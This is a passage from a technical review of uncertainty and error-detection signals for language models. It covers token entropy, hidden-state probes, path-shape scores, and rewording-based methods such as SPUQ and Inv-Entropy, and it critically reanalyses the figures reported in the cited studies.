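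But when rewording turns more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, most of the answers that change may have been right originally. Rewording Han and colleagues' 677 questions turned 195 of Qwen2.5-7B's right answers wrong. If the model solved its usual 92% or so of the originals, it got about 54 wrong. Even if all 54 wrong answers had changed too, nearly four in five changed answers would have been right originally. Methods that estimate confidence from agreement between rewordings therefore need rewordings that are no harder than the original.

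Rewording may not inherently favour right answers. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rephrased the answer options of multiple-choice questions and kept the version of each option that the model gave the highest probability. The log-probabilities of right and wrong options rose by similar amounts. For a 1-billion-parameter model on easy English science questions, the average rise was 1.50 for right options and 1.79 for wrong ones.

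Ordinary uncertainty could also fully explain a link between instability and error. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images. One model changed 74% of its answers when questions were reworded, yet was right 78.7% of the time. Additional training lowered the rate of changes to 13%. For the retrained model, the entropy of the answer to a single wording predicted changes with an AUROC of 0.823. Discarding the 20% of answers with the highest entropy reduced the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3% and the rate of changes from 12.1% to 5.7%.

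These figures imply that the discarded fifth contained about 69% of the errors and 62% of the changes. Suppose errors and changes were unrelated within that fifth, and also unrelated among the remaining answers. Even then, about 20% of changed answers would be wrong, compared with 7% of unchanged ones. Instability would look like a useful error signal even though rewording added no information beyond entropy. To rule this out, a study would have to compare changed and unchanged answers with similar entropy.

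*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses measures that could at least establish how often unstable answers are wrong. They include the share of right answers that become wrong, the share of wrong answers that become right, and the mismatch rate, which is how often the original answer differs from the most common answer across several rewordings. Together with the original accuracy, these allow a direct calculation:

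share of mismatches that were wrong originally = 1 − (accuracy × share of right answers that become wrong) / mismatch rate

If accuracy is 80%, the mismatch rate is 12% and 5% of right answers become wrong under rewording, then two thirds of the mismatches (1 − 0.04/0.12) involve an original answer that was wrong. Mismatches would flag 40% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, for an AUROC of 0.675. The test would miss the other 60% of wrong answers because they would match the most common answer across the rewordings.

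## Signals from a single ordinary run

A single ordinary run produces token probabilities and hidden states, which can serve as error signals with little or no extra computation, whereas comparing answers to several wordings of a question takes several runs.

### Token probability and entropy

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave to the words it wrote. If the model wrote token x_t at position t with probability p_t(x_t), that token's surprise is

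−log p_t(x_t)

This is 0 for a certain token and grows as the token becomes less likely. Token entropy also takes the alternatives into account:

H_t = −Σ_x p_t(x) log p_t(x)

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens have half each.

A long solution has hundreds of these values, and there is no obviously right way to combine them. If a model gives every token of a 100-token solution a probability of 0.98, the surprises add up to 2.0. If one of those tokens, such as a number in a sum, had a probability of 0.5, the total would be 2.7. But a 200-token solution with 0.98 throughout has a total of 4.0, so the extra length raises the sum more than the doubtful number does. Averaging removes the effect of length but nearly hides the doubtful number, because the average only rises from 0.020 to 0.027. Taking the highest single value would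 find the number, but it would also flag places where the model had a free choice of words.

A choice between synonyms can look like doubt because the model assigns probabilities to words, not meanings. If a model is about to state its conclusion and gives 40% to "So", 35% to "Thus" and 25% to "Therefore", the entropy is 1.08 nats. If it gives 90% to "22" and 10% to "24", the entropy is only 0.33 nats, even though this is the choice that can change the answer.

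How the token values are combined affects how well they predict errors. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B attempt 86 competition problems three times each. Token entropy computed over the whole solution predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62, while a version computed over short windows of tokens reached 0.74.

Solution length is an even easier signal to obtain, since anyone who can see the text can count the tokens. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, compared both signals with StALT, their own hidden-state score. The table shows AUROC averaged over their five reasoning models, from Qwen3-1.7B to gpt-oss-20b.

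| Signal | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro, science and maths | MMLU-Pro, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Solution length | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| StALT | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Length beat entropy on every dataset. For gpt-oss-20b, entropy was close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.57. Compared with length, entropy did best on the non-science subjects, where it matched or slightly beat length for all three Qwen3 models (0.69 to 0.72). These questions depend more on recall, so an uncertain word may more often be the answer itself.

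The same comparison includes perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise. For most models, its AUROC is about as far below 0.5 as entropy's is above it. The researchers probably reversed its sign by mistake, so the low values aren't evidence against token probabilities.

### Instability along one run

*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* adds a measure of how quickly the model's predictions change as it writes. At each step, the score combines the entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence D_t between the current next-token distribution and the previous one:

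I_t = D_t + H_t

A whole solution's score is its highest I_t. The calculation requires only the probabilities of the top 50 tokens, which some providers give users.

D_t measures change over time by comparing the model's prediction for one position with its prediction for the next. Measuring sensitivity to a perturbation requires comparing predictions for the same position with and without the disturbance. A model's predictions may change sharply from word to word even if it writes exactly the same text under noise.

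Predictions should change sharply in any normal sentence. After "The pens", a model may give "cost" a probability of 98%, and after "cost" it may give "12" a probability of 98%. The two distributions barely overlap, so D_t is close to its maximum of 0.69 even though both predictions were confident. On the first 300 GSM8K problems, the highest D_t alone had an AUROC of 0.511 for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.650 for the highest entropy alone and 0.657 for the combined score. Complete distributions would have the same problem, although the researchers suggest that D_t fails because they recorded only the top tokens.

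A control experiment also suggests that the score mostly measures the most uncertain moment in the solution. When the researchers shuffled the order of the distributions within each solution and recalculated everything, the AUROC fell only from 0.657 to 0.652. If the score depended on how the reasoning unfolds, the AUROC should have fallen much more.

The researchers also tested six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on complete datasets. The AUROC was between 0.643 and 0.714 on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and between 0.568 and 0.675 on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. A longer solution has more chances of a high peak, so they repeated the GSM8K test using only the first 50 tokens, and the AUROC dropped to between 0.565 and 0.654.

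Some of the errors may have come from solutions being cut off rather than from faulty reasoning. The paper reports a limit of 128 new tokens per answer, which is short for a written solution, and Qwen2.5-7B got only 50% of the GSM8K problems right, compared with its usual score of about 92%. If the limit cut off many solutions, the uncertainty score was partly predicting which solutions would exceed it.

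The signal reversed on 300 questions from ReClor, the multiple-choice reasoning test, with an AUROC of 0.054. The researchers attribute this to answers that were stable but wrong. However, Llama-3.2-1B got only 2.7% of the questions right, or about eight, while random guessing among four options would get 25%. The scoring compared the first line of the output with the correct answer, which probably rejected many answers because of their format. If so, the AUROC may be this low only because the few accepted answers were written differently.

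#### Early and late peaks

The paper also argues that the timing of the peak matters. It calls early instability "corrective", because the model still has time to recover, and late instability "destructive". In 100 GSM8K solutions by Llama-3.2-1B, 46% of the 57 with a peak in the first quarter were right, compared with 35% of the 29 with a peak in the second quarter. Only two of the 14 with a peak in the second half were right. The order was the same when the researchers looked for the peak within the first 50 tokens. The late group was larger in that test, and 28% of its 53 solutions were right.

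The timing of a peak may therefore carry some information, but the experiment does not show that models with early peaks corrected anything. A model has the most freedom in its wording at the start of a solution, where it can begin with "To", "Let's" or "First", so a high peak there may be harmless. A late peak is more likely to fall on a calculation or the final answer.

The paper's theory doesn't settle the matter. One theorem concludes that late recovery seldom leads to a right answer, but it also assumes this. Another gives a lower bound on D_t that grows with the shift in the hidden state, so a small D_t rules out a large shift. It doesn't show that a large D_t implies a large shift, so it doesn't justify reading a large D_t as a sign of internal upheaval.

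### Probes trained to predict success

Probes use the hidden states directly, which may contain information that the next-token probabilities leave out. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, tested how early a probe can predict whether a solution will be correct. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B attempt problems from AQuA (multiple-choice algebra questions), mathematical olympiads and Chinese school exercises. For each model and collection, they kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

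The probe is a small neural network that takes the hidden state of the latest token at one layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, and outputs a probability of success. It has about 1.1 million weights, while the language model has 7 or 8 billion, so running it adds very little computation. For comparison, the researchers trained BERT, a much smaller language model, to make the same prediction from the text alone. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

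| Model and problems | Probe, before writing | Probe, halfway | Probe, at the end | Text only, before writing | Text only, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0 | 60.1 | 69.4 | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4 | 76.5 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama, school | 69.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7 | 65.1 | 80.2 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.9 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
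| Mistral, school | 67.1 | 67.8 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 68.5 |

Before the model writes anything, the probe can only estimate how hard the question is for that model. BERT can do much of this from the question's wording, and the probe beats it by only 4 percentage points on average. By the end of the solution, the lead grows to 9 points, which suggests that the hidden states also reflect how the solution went. A stronger text model than BERT might close some of that gap.

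Mistral's jump on AQuA is simpler to explain, because the model often wrote that the question seemed to contain a mistake when its result matched none of the options. These remarks appear in the text, and BERT's accuracy also rose.

Two other details may make the probes look better than they are. The researchers tried every layer and seem to have chosen the best one by its results on the test questions. They also stopped solutions at 512 tokens. Llama's olympiad solutions averaged about 400, so many probably hit the limit, and a probe that predicts length would then do well. However, GPT-4o mini marked most of the answers, and it agreed with human markers on 91% to 95% of Llama's test solutions. Some of the labels are therefore wrong, which would tend to lower the measured accuracy.

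The probe can predict from early hidden states that a calculation will work before the model has found the answer. On olympiad problems, its predictions for Llama were as good before the first word as at the end of the solution. But when the researchers interrupted Llama 30% of the way through 100 of these solutions and asked for the answer, it was right 18 times, about as often as when it answers with no written reasoning.

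It is not clear how well such probes work on reasoning models, whose solutions run to thousands of tokens. No method did well on these models in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' benchmark.

#### Semantic entropy probes and new tasks

A correctness probe requires an answer key for its training questions, but researchers can train a probe without one by having it predict semantic entropy instead. To calculate semantic entropy, they sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same, such as "8 dollars" and "$8", and compute the entropy over the groups. The probe then learns to predict that value from the hidden states of one run. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, credit Kossen and colleagues (2024) with showing that hidden states from a single run allow an efficient approximation of semantic entropy.

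Training such a probe requires repeated answers, but using it takes only one run. The probe is limited because it learns to predict disagreement among answers rather than error. If a model always answers 22 to Ana's question, the semantic entropy is zero, and a perfect probe would give that wrong answer the best possible score.

Probes trained on one kind of question often do worse on another, as Luan and colleagues found with their Lyapunov Probes and Srey and colleagues found with classifiers that read raw hidden states. Afzal and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same collection, so their figures don't measure this loss. Liang and colleagues also conclude from earlier work that internal signals of truthfulness don't carry over to every task. Anyone using a probe on a new kind of question should therefore test it on such questions first, which again requires some known answers.

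### The shape of the hidden-state path

Another group of signals describes the path that the hidden states follow during a run. Most studies of these signals add no noise and test whether the path has a different shape when the solution is wrong.

Furuya and Tanimura designed StALT to work without training. Let h(t, ℓ) be the hidden state of token t at layer ℓ. The score is

StALT = average over t of Σ_ℓ w(t, ℓ) · ‖h(t, ℓ) − h(t − 1, ℓ)‖

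The distance measures how far a layer's state has moved since the previous token. The weight w(t, ℓ) is a softmax over ‖h(t, ℓ) − h(t, ℓ − 1)‖, so it is largest for the layers that change the current token's state the most. One layer usually gets nearly all the weight. Using only the layer with the largest weight left the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 unchanged to four decimal places.

In the reasoning models, right solutions generally had higher scores, meaning that their hidden states moved further from token to token. In the study of CODI and COCONUT, by contrast, noise moved the hidden states further when the answer was wrong. Movement during an ordinary run and movement caused by noise are different quantities, so one can be larger for right answers while the other is larger for wrong ones.

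StALT performed slightly worse on average than plain solution length in the earlier table. It still separated correct from incorrect solutions of similar length by Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, so it measures more than length, but Furuya and Tanimura report this check for only that model and dataset. On the two models without reasoning training, StALT was mostly close to chance.

Whether a high path score suggests a correct or an incorrect answer can also depend on the model. Chain-of-Embedding, an older score, combines the size and angle of changes between layers. One version had an AUROC of 0.73 on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. Using the published direction would have ranked Qwen3-8B's answers mostly backwards. Users therefore need labeled answers to find the right direction, even though such scores can be calculated without them.

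A higher average StALT score does not mean a better model either. Furuya and Tanimura trained Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to the problems in their test. Its accuracy on those problems rose slightly while StALT fell. On GPQA, turning on the model's thinking mode raised its accuracy and lowered StALT.

#### Path shape or problem difficulty

Masoomi and colleagues reduced each hidden state to 15 main directions of variation, then trained a classifier on seven features of the path, including its average position, start and end points, and average speed. From the first 20% of each solution, the classifier predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.88 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0.77 for the 1.5B model and 0.88 for the 7B model. From complete solutions, it reached 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90.

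These figures are high, but the choice of problems makes them hard to interpret. Half of the 86 problems came from the easiest level of the MATH dataset and half from the hardest. The 7B model got 96% of its attempts right on the easy problems and 48% on the hard ones. A score based only on a problem's difficulty level would have an AUROC of 0.78 for the 0.5B model, 0.84 for the 1.5B model and 0.80 for the 7B model. The 1.5B model's complete path therefore added almost nothing to the difficulty label.

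The path contains information about difficulty. Masoomi and colleagues counted how many directions it takes to capture a given share of the variation along a path. Capturing 95% took 155 directions for the 7B model's solutions to easy problems and 285 for its solutions to hard ones, and counts like these separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.96. Longer solutions can fill more directions, so length may explain part of this difference. Gjølbye and colleagues corrected for length and still found a link between difficulty and path shape, though it was weaker outside competitive programming.

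The first 20% of a solution also can't be identified until the solution is finished, so a test with a fixed limit of 64 tokens is more realistic. The classifier still reached 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84 in that test. It beat token entropy by 0.91 to 0.62 on the 7B model but, unlike token entropy, it needs labelled solutions for training.

#### Paths across a conversation

Liang and colleagues followed paths over whole conversations, with one hidden state per turn. Their agents solved maths and coding tasks whose details arrived bit by bit, or handled customer requests for an airline and a shop. One of their measures, which they call temporal curvature, is the cosine of the angle between two successive moves:

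κ_t = (v_t · v_(t−1)) / (‖v_t‖ ‖v_(t−1)‖), where v_t = h_t − h_(t−1)

A value of 1 means the state keeps moving in the same direction, and −1 means it turns back. The other measure, the variance slope, measures whether the states spread out as the conversation goes on.

Failed conversations had an average κ 0.03 to 0.15 lower in all six combinations of task and model, and their states spread out less. The difference in spread was not statistically significant for the airline tasks. The paper reports no AUROC, so it is unclear how well either measure would identify individual failures.

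Liang and colleagues interpret low values of κ as reversals in the model's internal direction. But if the states were independent random draws around a fixed point, κ would average about −0.5 without any reversal in reasoning. The agents' actions also differed in the airline tasks, where 39% of three-action sequences in failed conversations included a change to the database, compared with 15% in successful ones. The path may therefore reflect what the agent was doing as much as whether its reasoning had gone wrong.

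The researchers also used κ to decide when two Qwen3 models should switch on their thinking mode. The models' average success rate on the customer-service tasks was 39.4%, compared with 24.1% without thinking. However, this policy also made the models think during the first two turns. Thinking in those two turns alone gave about 35%, as did thinking at every turn.

A second policy turned thinking on when the variance slope was high, even though high slopes had been associated with success. It still reached 38.1%. Since a trigger that seems to select the wrong conversations worked almost as well, the benefit may come mostly from thinking at some later turns rather than from recognising conversations that are about to fail.

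### Requirements and comparisons with perturbation

These signals all need just one run, but they differ in the access and labels they require.

| Signal | Access | Labels | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, entropy, peak instability | Probabilities of the top tokens | None | Almost none |
| Correctness probe | Hidden states at one layer | Thousands of solutions marked right or wrong | Very little after training |
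| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | No answer key, but several answers to each training question | Very little after training |
| StALT | Hidden states at all layers for every token | A few, to check the direction | Little |
| Classifier on path features | Hidden states at one layer for every token | Solutions marked right or wrong | Little after training |

Token entropy is the single-run signal that has been most clearly compared with perturbation, and which of the two detects errors better depends on the task. Wen and colleagues' directed perturbation flagged the first wrong step in 12 to 25 percentage points more solutions than entropy did. For whole answers by Llama-3.2-1B, with both scores averaged per token, TokUR's sensitivity measure did better than entropy on MATH500 but worse on GSM8K.

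Perturbation has shown less of an advantage over probes. Luan and colleagues' Lyapunov Probe improved only slightly on an ordinary probe, and for most models little of that improvement came from the perturbed data. CCPS did clearly worse than two ordinary probes on questions about images. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Luan and colleagues included a semantic entropy probe in their comparisons.

*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* and the three studies that tested path scores against correctness don't include a perturbation method either. The work on CODI and COCONUT comes closest to a comparison. Noise moved the hidden states further for wrong answers than for right ones, although the average paths without noise were nearly the same for both. But the researchers compared those paths in only two dimensions, and a classifier using all the dimensions might have told right answers from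 wrong ones without noise.

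## Agreement between repeated answers, reworded questions and stated confidence

People who use a model through a chat window often can't read its hidden states or add noise to its activations, but they can repeat a question, reword it, or ask the model how sure it is. Rewording is the closest they can get to measuring sensitivity to input noise.

### Counting answers and meanings

Suppose a model answers Ana's question five times with "8 dollars", "$8", "eight dollars", "Ana gets 8 dollars back" and "18 dollars". If every distinct text counts as a separate answer, the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, the maximum for five runs. Grouping the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, leaves a group of four and a group of one:

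H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50 nats

A simple program can group answers that are numbers or multiple-choice letters, and answer entropy then equals semantic entropy. Grouping free-text answers requires a second model that judges whether one statement follows from another. Two answers belong in the same group if each follows from the other.

Grouping works less well for longer answers. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that the number of groups rose with the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to reading questions, with a correlation of 0.83. When every answer forms its own group, semantic entropy is at its maximum, even if the answers nearly agree. Nguyen and colleagues therefore skip the grouping and calculate a score from the similarity of every pair of answers.

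Self-consistency means taking the most common final answer from several runs. The share of runs that gave that answer, 80% in the example, can serve as a confidence score. This score ignores how the other answers are distributed. Splits of 3–2 and 3–1–1 both give 60%, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95.

Another limitation of entropy is that it ignores the answer shown to the user when that answer comes from a separate run. If the displayed answer is "18 dollars", the entropy of the five runs is still 0.50, although four of them contradict it. SelfCheckGPT compares the displayed answer with each of the five runs. If it detected contradictions perfectly, its error score would be 0.8 for "18 dollars" and 0.2 for "8 dollars".

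### Asking the model how sure it is

Having the model end its answer with a confidence percentage takes the least computation, but models often overstate their confidence. In Wang and Zhang's benchmark, Qwen3-4B got 26% of HotpotQA questions right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.64 implies an average stated confidence of about 91%. Its stated confidence was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73.

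Verbalized probability distribution (VPD) prompting asks a model for several possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1, including one for "none of the above". For example, a model might give 70% to 8 dollars, 20% to 18 dollars and 10% to neither. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, VPD raised the AUROC to 0.80 and cut the ECE to 0.20. Wang and Zhang suggest that the format makes the model compare alternatives instead of judging one answer by itself. They also caution that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows.

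### SPUQ

*SPUQ* (2024) describes a method that changes both the prompt and the sampling temperature. The prompt changes can include rewording the question, inserting meaningless tokens or rewriting the system's general instructions. The model answers the original question x_0 and each changed version x_i, and the method compares the answers:

confidence = Σ_i s(x_0, x_i) · s(y_0, y_i) / Σ_i s(x_0, x_i)

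y_0 and y_i are the answers, and s is the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings. The closest rewordings get the most weight, because a loose rewording may have changed the question.

For example, suppose four rewordings have similarities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60 to Ana's original question. The first three lead to the original answer, "8 dollars", and the last leads to "18 dollars". If the similarity between those two answers is 0, the confidence is 2.75/3.35, or 0.82. But an embedding model may give "8 dollars" and "18 dollars" a similarity of 0.9 because the phrases are so alike. The confidence then rises to 0.98 even though one rewording led to a different answer, which is a serious weakness for arithmetic.

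A second version of SPUQ doesn't compare answers at all. It asks for the model's confidence under each wording and takes the average.

### Inv-Entropy

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, begin with a theoretical argument for rewording. A harmless rewording doesn't change the correct answer, so it moves the question only in directions where the correct function is flat. For a model f̂ that outputs a single number, they prove that small Gaussian perturbations in those directions give

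variance of the output / σ² ≈ ‖∇f̂‖² sin² θ

where θ is the angle between the model's gradient and that of the correct function. This avoids a problem with random embedding noise, which can penalise a model for reacting to the digits in a calculation. A model that follows the correct function has θ = 0 and doesn't vary. However, so does a model whose output is always exactly 10 too high, so the result concerns misaligned gradients, not wrong answers.

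The method itself uses two tables of similarities, one for every pair of wordings and one for every pair of answers. Dividing each row by its sum turns the tables into matrices of probabilities, P_x for the wordings and P_y for the answers. Their product describes a two-step random walk, first to a similar answer and then to a similar wording:

P(x_i | y_j) = (P_y P_x)[j, i]

H = −Σ_i P(x_i | y_i) ln P(x_i | y_i)

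H should be higher when the answers don't follow the pattern of the questions. It uses one number from each row of the product, and those numbers don't have to add up to 1, so it isn't strictly an entropy.

Suppose there are five wordings, and every pair has a similarity of 0.8. H is 1.61 if all five answers agree, 1.63 if one has nothing in common with the others, and 1.71 if all five are completely different. This narrow range doesn't affect the AUROC.

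If every pair of wordings had a similarity of 1, however, every entry in the product would be 1/5, and H would be 1.61 whatever the answers were. Perfect paraphrases would make the score useless, so the method depends on the similarity model measuring some difference between the wordings.

This may help explain why the score worked better with GAAP, an algorithm that Song and colleagues designed to produce more varied rewordings. They attribute the improvement to GAAP testing robustness more thoroughly. But some of GAAP's variety comes from changes in meaning. In their example, a question about which golfer won the British and US Opens becomes a question about which "driver" or "medalist" did.

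### Separating rewording from chance

When a model's answer changes after a rewording, the cause may be sampling randomness rather than the new wording. Suppose a model answers 8 half the time and 18 half the time. Sampling randomness could produce this split under every wording. Alternatively, the model could be sensitive to wording, always answering 8 to half the wordings and 18 to the other half. SPUQ samples only one answer per wording, so its expected agreement is the same in both cases. Greedy decoding would remove the sampling randomness, but SPUQ deliberately raises the temperature.

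In the main set-up of Inv-Entropy, the model answers ten wordings of a question five times each. The method picks one answer per wording at random, calculates H, and averages the result over 30 such draws. Averaging makes the score less dependent on any single draw, but sampling randomness still contributes to it. Song and colleagues found that the score was higher at a temperature of 1.4 than at 0.3 for 76% to 94% of questions, depending on the dataset. They consider this a strength because they want the score to capture both kinds of uncertainty.

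The fifty answers would allow a cleaner separation, using the same subtraction as TokUR:

effect of wording = entropy of all answers together − average entropy within each wording

In the example, the difference is 0 if the model splits its answers evenly under every wording and 0.69 if the wording determines the answer. With only five answers per wording, the estimate would tend to be too high, because chance differences between wordings would be counted as real ones. Neither method calculates this difference.

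### The 24-method benchmark

Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA, CoQA and TruthfulQA. They tested SPUQ and Inv-Entropy only on the first three, which require free-form answers. Sampling methods used five answers to the same question at a temperature of 1.0, while SPUQ and Inv-Entropy used one answer to each of five wordings of the question.

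The table gives averages over the twelve combinations of model and free-form dataset. Deg and kernel language entropy both treat the answers as a network linked by similarity of meaning. Deg is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| Deg | 0.782 | 0.135 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.781 | 0.133 |
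| SPUQ | 0.776 | 0.145 |
| Inv-Entropy | 0.756 | 0.120 |
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| VPD, one run | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| Stated confidence, five runs | 0.808 | 0.121 |
| VPD, five runs | 0.825 | 0.086 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 |

SPUQ ranked sixth of the eleven sampling methods by AUROC, less than 0.01 behind the best. Inv-Entropy ranked last by AUROC but had the lowest ECE of the eleven and ranked third on the Brier score. Its calibration is harder to interpret because the researchers reserved only 50 questions for converting scores such as H into confidences.

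A single run with VPD ranked answers almost as well as SPUQ with five answers. Averaging VPD's probabilities over five runs did much better than any method based on agreement alone. The comparison isn't exact, because the sampling methods all scored the same low-temperature answer, while the five-run versions of stated confidence chose their own answers. Accuracy was about 70% in both cases, though.

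DiNCo and SteerConf combine several signals. DiNCo checks whether the model is also confident in incompatible answers. If the model gives a confidence of 0.9 to "8 dollars" and 0.6 to "18 dollars", DiNCo lowers the first figure to about 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. It then averages this with the agreement between repeated answers.

SteerConf asks the same question with instructions that urge different degrees of caution. It multiplies the average stated confidence by a measure of how steady that confidence is and by the share of prompts that led to the most common answer. It had the best average AUROC, but VPD came within 0.001 of it without perturbing the prompt, so there's no reason to credit perturbation for the result. The cautious instructions can also harm calibration. With SteerConf, GPT-5-mini got 96% of CoQA questions right but had an ECE of 0.44.

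#### Where rewording helped

The results differ between the datasets, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the AUROC for each dataset, averaged over the four models. The "embedding similarity" method takes five answers to the original wording and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs.

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPUQ | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.728 |
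| Inv-Entropy | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.706 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.766 | 0.773 | 0.757 |
| Deg | 0.783 | 0.800 | 0.762 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.733 |

On TriviaQA, SPUQ and Inv-Entropy beat all nine methods that repeat the original question, but on CoQA they were the two worst methods. CoQA's questions often depend on earlier turns of a conversation, so they may be harder to reword without changing what they refer to.

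Comparing SPUQ with embedding similarity is the fairest test of rewording, because both use five answers and the same embedding model. SPUQ, which rewords the question, scored about 0.04 higher on TriviaQA and 0.02 higher on HotpotQA, but 0.03 lower on CoQA. Some of the difference may come from the formulas, since SPUQ compares one answer with each of the others, while embedding similarity compares all pairs.

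SPUQ might do better with a different similarity measure. Wang and Zhang found that checking whether answers support or contradict each other generally ranked errors better than comparing embeddings, which can miss a conflicting date or quantity. They didn't test SPUQ with such a check.

On TriviaQA, rewording helped most with the stronger models. For GPT-5-mini, SPUQ had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.764 for the best method without rewording and 0.708 for semantic entropy. For Qwen3-4B, SPUQ and Deg were practically equal. A strong model may repeat a mistake when the question is repeated word for word but change its answer when the question is reworded. The evidence is weak, however, because GPT-5-mini made only 58 errors on this dataset.

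Agreement did much worse on TruthfulQA, where the model chooses from given options. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.795 for a single run of VPD. T3, which has the model argue for each option before assigning probabilities, did best at 0.858.

The models in this benchmark reasoned before they answered, but the questions mostly tested factual knowledge and reading. None required a long mathematical solution, so the rankings may not apply to problems that do.

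### Why Inv-Entropy did better in its own tests

Song and colleagues report that Inv-Entropy had a higher AUROC than seven established methods on all five datasets. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo for the main comparison. LUQ, one of the strongest competing methods, measures, sentence by sentence, how well answers support one another.

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
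| Inv-Entropy, five answers per wording | 0.788 | 0.740 | 0.703 | 0.780 | 0.695 |
| Inv-Entropy, one answer per wording | 0.743 | 0.720 | 0.659 | 0.604 | 0.677 |
| Deg | 0.734 | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.608 | 0.678 |
| LUQ | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.675 | 0.648 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.661 | 0.518 | 0.589 |

The number of answers explains much of the conflict with Wang and Zhang's results. Inv-Entropy used 50 answers per question here and five in the benchmark. With one answer per wording, its average AUROC in this table falls from 0.741 to 0.681, compared with 0.670 for LUQ. That version still used ten wordings, twice as many as in the benchmark. The paper doesn't state how many answers the competing methods used.

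The comparison also depends on temperature. The competing methods' TriviaQA results are identical to those that Song and colleagues report elsewhere for a temperature of 0.3. At such a low temperature, a model seldom varies its answers to the same wording, so semantic entropy has little variation to measure. At a temperature of 1.4, semantic entropy's AUROC rose to 0.732, and LUQ slightly outperformed Inv-Entropy, by 0.817 to 0.810.

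Kernel language entropy, one of the competing methods, may have had its sign reversed. Its AUROCs in the main comparison were 0.33 to 0.36, well below chance, although it was among the best sampling methods in the benchmark. With the sign corrected, it would have reached 0.845 on TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.4, higher than Inv-Entropy.

SPUQ wasn't among the competing methods, so these results don't show which method uses reworded questions better. In the benchmark, SPUQ had the higher AUROC on average and on each of the three datasets.

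The GSM8K results don't test written mathematical reasoning, because the prompt asked for only the final result. Inv-Entropy's AUROC was 0.017 higher than Deg's and had a standard deviation of 0.051. With Llama-3.1-8B, Inv-Entropy had an AUROC of 0.582 on GSM8K and a standard deviation of 0.118, so it may have done no better than guessing.

### Answer instability on reasoning tasks

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested answer entropy without rewording the questions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered 130 questions five times at a temperature of 0.7. The set had 50 questions from GSM8K, 50 from MMLU and 30 tasks with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. They counted an error when a model's majority answer was wrong.

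In 421 of the 520 combinations of question and model, all five answers agreed, and the shared answer was wrong in 40 of those (9.5%). In the other 99, the majority answer was wrong 61 times (61.6%). Entropy had an AUROC of 0.680 on GSM8K, 0.656 on MMLU and 0.963 on the constraint tasks.

The GSM8K figure is very uncertain. The reported accuracies imply that the four models together got only 12 of their 200 GSM8K answers wrong.

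The high figure for the constraint tasks is partly circular. A program checked whether each output met the constraint, and the researchers calculated entropy from the results of those checks instead of from the outputs. The signal therefore measured how often correctness changed, and anyone who can run the check already knows which outputs are wrong.

These tasks account for 30 of the 101 errors. A stable error can at best tie with a right answer, so an AUROC of 0.963 requires at least 28 of the 30 to be unstable. That leaves at most 33 unstable errors among the 71 on GSM8K and MMLU, so on these ordinary questions the five runs disagreed on fewer than half of the wrong answers.

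#### Answering only when the runs agree

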